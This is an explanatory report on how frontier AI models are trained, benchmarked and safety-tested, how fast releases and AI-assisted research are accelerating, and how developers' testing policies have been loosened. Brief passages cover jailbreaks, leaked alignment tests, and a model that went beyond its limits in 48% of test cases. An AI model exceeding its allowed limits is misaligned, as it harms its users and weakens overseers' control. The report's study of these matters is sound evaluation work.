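Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a very complex software task can occasionally cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and says OpenAI has bought hundreds. A convincing copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. A developer that wants to be the only customer pays four to five times as much. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

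The compute used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs, so saving a few hundred dollars by buying a badly made task makes little sense. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but even at a tenth of its estimate, the compute would cost more than the cheapest tasks.

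Some suppliers now build environments from the records of real companies. Ooak, a startup in Paris, pays $50,000 to $1 million for a company's emails, chats and project files, removes personal details, and reconstructs the work as tasks. For example, it can match an order with a record of whether the goods arrived. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports the company's claim of annualized revenue above $100 million, which Ooak based on only two months. Some people suspect a bubble, because a model that applies what it has learned to related work would need fewer examples. AI developers also tell Ooak as little as possible about what they want, since a request could reveal which skills they are working on. This makes it harder for outside safety testers to know which abilities to look for.

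Developers can also have models generate training data. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an opinion essay, describes how this works once a benchmark has shown a weakness. A model writes new examples, often starting from a real document so that the facts are right and the examples vary. The developer keeps the examples that pass a check. For software repairs, the check can be whether the repaired program passes its tests. A company can use large models it never releases to produce such data for the smaller ones it sells.

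### Contamination

A benchmark becomes contaminated when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Khatri and colleagues took the usual precaution of removing problems found in two mathematics benchmarks from the data they used to prepare their model for RL.

Removing copies does not solve the whole problem, because a developer can still generate thousands of new questions in the same style as a benchmark, and the model may learn the style better than the skill. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives this as a reason some models score very well on benchmarks and then disappoint users. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the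 highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Training aimed at benchmarks could explain part of the gap, but the work may also be harder than the benchmarks.

Contamination can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. If the answers to a test of dangerous biological knowledge leak into the training data, the model may seem more dangerous, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. Leaked scenarios from an alignment test may make the model seem safer.

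### Why a dangerous result needs a decision

Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 office tasks. Everyone involved knows that the next step is to build training tasks around the 70 failures. Engineers can do this without asking the company's leaders for permission, and customers will pay for the improvement. But Barber and Denain's interviewees say that it is difficult to produce many tasks without letting their quality fall.

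Suppose the model completes 30 of 100 simulated break-ins. Here the successes are the problem, and training on the failures would make it worse. Someone has to decide whether 30 is too many and, if so, pay for safeguards or accept a delay. A busy company can easily put that decision off. It may even find the 70 failed break-ins useful for training, since the same skill is a selling point.

Engineers can, however, turn alignment failures into training data, much as they do with failures at office work. They can recreate the situation in which a model misbehaved and reward the model for stopping and reporting the obstacle instead. They can also use a successful jailbreak as an example to train a classifier to block later ones. The contrast between capability and safety testing therefore holds for dangerous abilities but much less for alignment and safeguards.

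OpenAI based a new test on the Hugging Face breach to measure whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without safeguards, went beyond its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result suggests that it has learned to respect limits more generally if its training included nothing like the test, but if the training included close copies, the result mostly shows that Astra learned those copies.

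An alignment test is useful because its scenarios represent the many situations that nobody has tested. Once a developer trains on those scenarios, they are no longer representative. Keeping a few scenarios out of training helps, but they may resemble the others too closely to show how the model behaves elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where some of their runs kept improving on problems held out from the training collection after progress on outside benchmarks had stalled.

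A test can become misleading even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints that each misbehave in 5% of situations, and tests each on 100 scenarios. There is a 98% chance that at least one checkpoint will misbehave no more than once in its test, by luck. If the developer releases that checkpoint because of its score, the reported rate will be 1% or less, although the true rate is 5%.

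One remedy is to have a separate team keep some tests secret from the people who train the model. But if the model fails a secret test, the trainers need to know what went wrong to fix it. Once they train on the failure, someone has to write a new test to find out whether the model has improved or has only learned that case.

### Several releases from one base model

Pre-training produces a base model, which a developer can then post-train many times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. This was 3.75% of the compute it had used for pre-training, so it could have run about 26 such rounds with the compute needed to pre-train another model. Developers now use more compute for RL, and Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Even so, a developer can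 improve a model several times before it has to pre-train a new base model.

Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, describes a model that changes slightly every day. Teams try different training methods, sometimes in parallel, and may combine the resulting weights. They can start from the base model or from a version that has had post-training. When a checkpoint performs well enough, the company prepares it for customers. Only a few checkpoints are released, partly because running many models at once is inefficient.

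Each release needs its own safety tests, because post-training can unintentionally change a model's skills. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. They also trained a second copy of the Qwen model on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. When given many attempts, one Qwen copy could solve more problems than the original model on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, and the other could solve fewer. These models are much smaller than frontier models, which may change in more regular ways. But a developer that tested only the first Qwen copy would have been wrong about the second, though they shared a base model and most of their training data.

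## How fast new models arrive and how much AI now contributes to building them

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new leading models within weeks or a few months of their previous ones. Both companies also say that AI does a growing share of the work of building them. If this help speeds up progress with each new model, testers will have to evaluate larger changes in ability in the same number of weeks.

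### The gaps between releases

| Developer | Model | Release | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 266 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 186 |
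| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 197 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 40 to 56 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 232 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 316 |

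The table leaves out limited previews, smaller models and many updates, so the long gaps overstate how long customers waited for something better. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol during the 266 days before GPT-6 Astra. A short gap also doesn't always mean that one model replaced another. Fable and Opus are separate product lines, so Opus 5.5 did not replace Fable 5.1 when it came out 21 days later, though Anthropic's safety team still had to test both.

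AI companies develop new models even when they release none to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic had kept for its own use. Anthropic finished training one in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

The number of releases is a poor measure of how much models have improved, because a company can divide a year's progress into two releases or six. Researchers therefore try to measure progress directly.

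### METR's time horizon

METR introduced one such measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length here means the time people need, and a model may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon and bases both on more than a hundred software tasks.

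| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the task set that METR revised in January 2026. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks, and its June value for GPT-5.6 Sol is in dispute.

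Estimates of how quickly horizons double depend on the period measured. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute are about four months. Over a year, horizons would become 3.3 times as long with a doubling time of seven months, 8 times as long with four months and 17 times as long with 89 days.

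The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. Some tasks had few or no successful human attempts, so METR had to estimate how long they would take. Errors in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If people actually need twice as long for every task, every horizon doubles and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to faster workers. Those tasks would then look too short, and METR would be underestimating the newest models most.

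Equal multiples of a model's time horizon do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so a model could move from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, took much more. This may have exaggerated progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it cannot explain the growth since then, because the later models were already past 30 minutes.

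METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of them. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

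### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single index. It simultaneously estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. It can also keep the index going after individual benchmarks become saturated.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by 6. o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 the following April. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. That last rise works out at about 16 points a year, a little above the trend.

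The index agrees fairly well with METR's measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. However, the two measures share a weakness. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic grading makes RL easiest, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

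AI ability also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims of exponential progress or a large jump need a scale on which every step represents the same improvement, and no existing measure provides one. Recent progress is a straight line on Epoch's scale but exponential on METR's, even though both describe much the same models, so the shape of a curve alone cannot show whether AI progress is accelerating. A change in slope on one scale is better evidence. Epoch AI found that growth in its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster that October.

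### What a tester loses in a few weeks

These trends allow a rough estimate of how quickly a test result goes out of date. Suppose an outside team has 22 days to test a model, or a developer replaces the model after 75 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The horizon of the best available model would meanwhile grow by these amounts:

| Doubling time | Growth in 22 days | Growth in 75 days |
|---|---|---|
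| 89 days | 19% | 79% |
| Four months | 13% | 53% |
| 196 days | 8% | 30% |

If horizons double every four months, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours during the test and to more than 24 hours by the next release.

A 53% longer horizon can correspond to a much smaller rise in a model's success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first test of the model found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Between those two horizons, task length doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cut the model's odds by about a third. If the same relationship holds for newer models, a successor with a 53% longer horizon would complete about 56% of the tasks that the older model completed half the time. After 22 days of progress, the figure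 would be 52%.

A team with 100 such tasks could not reliably detect either improvement, because two models often differ by six percentage points by chance alone. Epoch's index has the same problem. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by 2.9 points in 75 days, while the 90% interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score is 6.9 points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4.

This arithmetic assumes that progress is smooth, that dangerous skills improve at the same rate as software skills, and that a developer's private models follow the same trend as its public ones. None of this is certain. A company could train a model on the skill that testers fear and produce a much larger jump in a few weeks, or it could spend 75 days improving the look of the slides and spreadsheets its model makes, with little effect on how dangerous the model is. The average is useful for planning how often to test, but it cannot replace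 testing a particular model.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share is fairly easy to measure, but lines of code vary greatly in importance. Anthropic later tried a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect assessing its own work.

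OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. This is OpenAI's own assessment. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models also played a significant role in overseeing GPT-6 Astra's training, a first for the company.

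OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Low success rates on some kinds of work weaken the case for automation. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

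OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. When the company asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. A separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, and the median answer was 40%. The trade was hypothetical, so these answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of faster research.

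In November, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. The framework defines High as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level requires fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High.

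OpenAI used five tests to support this decision, which thezvi lists. The model has to find out why real research experiments at OpenAI failed, write faster programs for one of the company's chips, train a small language model in less time, improve a finished model on a given task, and compete on machine-learning problems. Thezvi was struck by a very large gain in the small-model training test. He considers the tests too narrow on their own, but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model. Results on all five can be checked by computer or against a known answer, but they show much less about whether the model can choose a promising research question.

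### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster progress

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the remaining part limits the gain. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose AI makes 80% of a 100-hour job ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the job takes 28 hours and the overall speed-up is about 3.6. Even if the 80 hours disappeared, the job would still take 20 hours and the speed-up would be 5.

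The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to p. If engineers used to spend a fifth of their time typing code and AI makes the typing ten times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.2 times faster. Engineers still have to decide what to build, read what the AI wrote and find its mistakes, and some of these tasks may take longer because there is more code to read.

Experiments can also become a bottleneck. Suppose researchers on a project spend four weeks writing code and analysing results and six weeks waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of less than 1.6 times. The researchers could use the spare time to test more ideas, but each test needs chips, and the AI agents take up chips that could otherwise run experiments.

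Better research can ease this limit. An AI system might make training code more efficient, stop hopeless experiments early or find an answer with a smaller run. The work would then need less compute, and p would be larger than it first appeared. OpenAI's survey suggests that many researchers expect agents to be worth more than a sizeable part of their compute, but it does not show that a whole company could trade compute for agents in the same way.

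### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined training records, compute figures and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

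Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported a ratio of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR also had data on newer, unreleased models.

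The factor of 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic employees gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. The answers could still be consistent with the lower estimate. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.7 times faster.

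Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. His concern about competitors is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a company that controlled what METR could publish.

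METR gives several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thought, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the last point, Naam similarly argues that Anthropic was behind the leading companies and had room to catch up, which would speed up its own progress without speeding up the industry's. Thezvi, who is much more worried than Naam, also allows for this possibility. The public Epoch index is fairly consistent with this explanation, since the best score across all companies has risen at a nearly steady rate since 2024.

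But the public index does not include the unreleased models on which part of METR's estimate depends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at released models could still see one jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models make that reading difficult. METR says it may have underestimated the change because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the investigation ended, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

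### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

People in the industry use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean AI speeding up the development of better AI, though some reserve it for systems that can build their successors without people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI's Pachocki has been more cautious, giving AI a smaller share of the credit for this year's faster progress.

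Even a one-time doubling of the pace would matter to testers. If a company's horizons had been doubling every four months, a pace 1.9 times as fast would cut the doubling time to about nine weeks, so horizons would more than double in 75 days. But the pace could then stay at that level. It would keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Fitting one straight line to a year of recent scores and another to the period before cannot establish this, because the method allows for only one change of pace.

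METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. It also heard that Anthropic's research was speeding up mainly because AI was assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

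Thezvi concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts depend on the remaining work being no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. The weak results on judgement in METR's November tests are a reason to doubt that assumption.

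Ramez Naam, a technology writer, rejects the extrapolations more broadly, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers while real research is messy. Using the companies' own data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

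Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times faster, which would make the benchmark estimates three or four times too high. Even the full gap with OpenAI is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, so Naam's case depends on his further claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly.

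OpenAI's figures support him on reliability but less so on overall progress. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's success rates for the two task lengths gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it extends a curve from two points to much shorter tasks, but it suggests why the two sides disagree about the same company. Agents can now complete much longer tasks some of the time, but they have become only a little better at completing short ones dependably. An agent that often fails still needs someone to check its work, which limits how far it can speed up research on its own.

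Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, bought more training tasks or run more experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, and the Anthropic records that might show this are largely redacted.

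Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, although Naam notes that the company expects to reach such a threshold soon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". The difference between 1.7 and 2 is well within the uncertainty of the measurements, so a policy with a threshold at 2 will depend heavily on who makes the estimate.

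There is good evidence of a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, which METR's team had not expected to find, but much weaker evidence that it will keep leading to further speed-ups. That evidence would become stronger if the internal scores kept rising at an increasing rate through 2027 while spending, staff and compute grew no faster than before, and if agents began to complete ordinary research tasks reliably without supervision.

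## When company policies and laws require a new round of testing

A developer that keeps improving its models needs a rule for deciding when its last safety test is out of date. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote rules based on effective compute, the amount of computing an older method would need to get the same result. All three have since moved to looser rules that rely more on their own judgement. The European Union and California now require companies to assess or report on risks at certain points, but let them decide much of the timing.

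### What can trigger a test

A company can tie a new round of testing to compute, to the calendar, to a stage of development or to a release. Before a training run starts, engineers know roughly how much compute it will use, so a compute trigger lets testers plan ahead, but it misses improvements that need little compute. A calendar deadline is easy for outsiders to check. However, if time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 in the six months that some policies allow between tests.

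According to METR, Microsoft's framework requires one screening during pre-training, another afterwards and another before deployment. Post-training is harder to divide into stages, because a company may have hundreds of checkpoints and no obvious last one. A release is a clear trigger for testing, but it comes too late to prevent harm during development, and it never happens if the company keeps the model for its own use.

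Some smaller developers use benchmark scores to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, promised to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower than another company's model that testers have already found to be below that threshold. This lets a company skip dangerous-capability tests on a weak model, but it works only if the benchmark tracks the dangerous skill.

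In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published policies included commitments on when or how often to test. The exceptions were those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI.

### The early numerical rules

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in that compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training.

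Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met this description if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If neither was true, Anthropic did not have to test further, although the official in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment.

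Anthropic measured increases in effective compute from the last model it had fully assessed. Suppose a company releases three models in a row, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. Measured from the last full assessment, the increases are 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9, so the third model passes the fourfold threshold and triggers a new assessment. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, it could keep releasing models this way for years without reaching that threshold.

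How often these rules require a test depends on how fast effective compute grows:

t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

Here t is the number of months between tests, m is the multiple in the rule and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g is 15. The efficiency figure is very uncertain, so the table also includes a g of 50, which assumes algorithms become ten times as efficient each year.

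| Rule | Months between tests at 15-fold growth | Months between tests at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI's draft) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 7.9 | 5.5 |

At the slower rate, Anthropic's two triggers would come at almost the same time. At either rate, Google DeepMind's three-month deadline would come long before its sixfold increase, so in practice the deadline would have determined when tests took place. The advantage of a multiple over a calendar deadline is that it brings tests closer together when progress speeds up.

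None of these rules was written for releases as frequent as those of late 2026. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it increases by a factor of only 1.7 in that period, too little to trigger a test under any of the three multiples. If it grows 50-fold a year, it increases by a factor of 2.2, enough to trigger a test only under OpenAI's multiple.

### Why compute multiples miss recent improvements

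A compute multiple works best as a trigger for new testing when developers improve models mainly through larger pre-training runs. If each round of reinforcement learning were as small as DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, a developer could run 80 rounds before the model's total training compute reached four times the original amount.

Effective compute is supposed to capture improvements in a model that a measure of raw computing power would miss. But a developer that measures improvement by loss (the model's error in predicting text) will still miss most of the gain from training the model to reason.

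Anthropic's use of automated tests in risky subjects avoided that difficulty, but a gain on such a test may have no equivalent in effective compute. For example, the older method might level off at 60% however much compute the developer adds, while the new model scores 70%. Anthropic also had no good measure for fine-tuning gains, and explained in its policy that it counted them in calendar months for that reason.

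A model can also become more dangerous without further training if users let it compute for longer or connect it to better tools. If a developer cuts the price of running a model by 90%, an attacker can make ten times as many attempts for the same money. OpenAI's policy accounts for this by treating the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible, but it does not establish when the model should be tested again.

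### The rules now in force

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company's main recurring duty under the policy is now to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports go beyond system cards by assessing the company's overall risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says the policy also gives Anthropic's senior executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) a chance to veto large advances in capability.

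Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's commitment on how to respond to a bad test result. The company had earlier promised to delay development that might be dangerous. It would now continue developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

Anthropic had released four more versions by 8 July. According to its list of changes, version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for updates on individual models between reports.

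These updates matter because a Risk Report can quickly become outdated. On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report that covered Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. If it uses the full six months, its next regular report will not be due until February 2027.

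OpenAI ties its tests mainly to deployment. Its Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and AI agents for internal use that substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it chooses a checkpoint to test during development. The company is rewriting this framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also wants safety documentation before each frontier RL run continues.

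OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

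The last exception is reasonable as long as the successor is released on schedule. Suppose a model is due for its check on 1 July and its successor is due for release on 25 July. OpenAI can skip the check, but if the successor then fails its own safety tests, customers will keep using the older model with an outdated report. This could easily happen, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

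Google DeepMind no longer sets a numerical threshold for retesting. Version 3.0 of its framework required a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company ran automated benchmarks to check for such an increase, for example at the end of a training run, and decided for itself what counted as meaningful. Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0 in 2026.

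Other companies kept fixed testing intervals longer. In the policies METR compared in December 2025, Microsoft called for a screening at least every six months, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Both companies issued new versions of their policies in 2026.

### How companies revise their own rules

A promise to test every six months offers little assurance if the company can quietly change it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much this happens. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared commitments across twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of a promise or the consequence of a bad result.

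Zhu then compared the revisions with the companies' own accounts of them, such as lists of changes or blog posts. He found 392 material changes in the eight revisions that had such an account. The companies described 140 of them clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. They described another 134 only in general terms, such as saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, and did not mention the remaining 118. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions that Zhu examined.

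Companies weakened commitments much more often than they strengthened them. Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes across all twelve revisions weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

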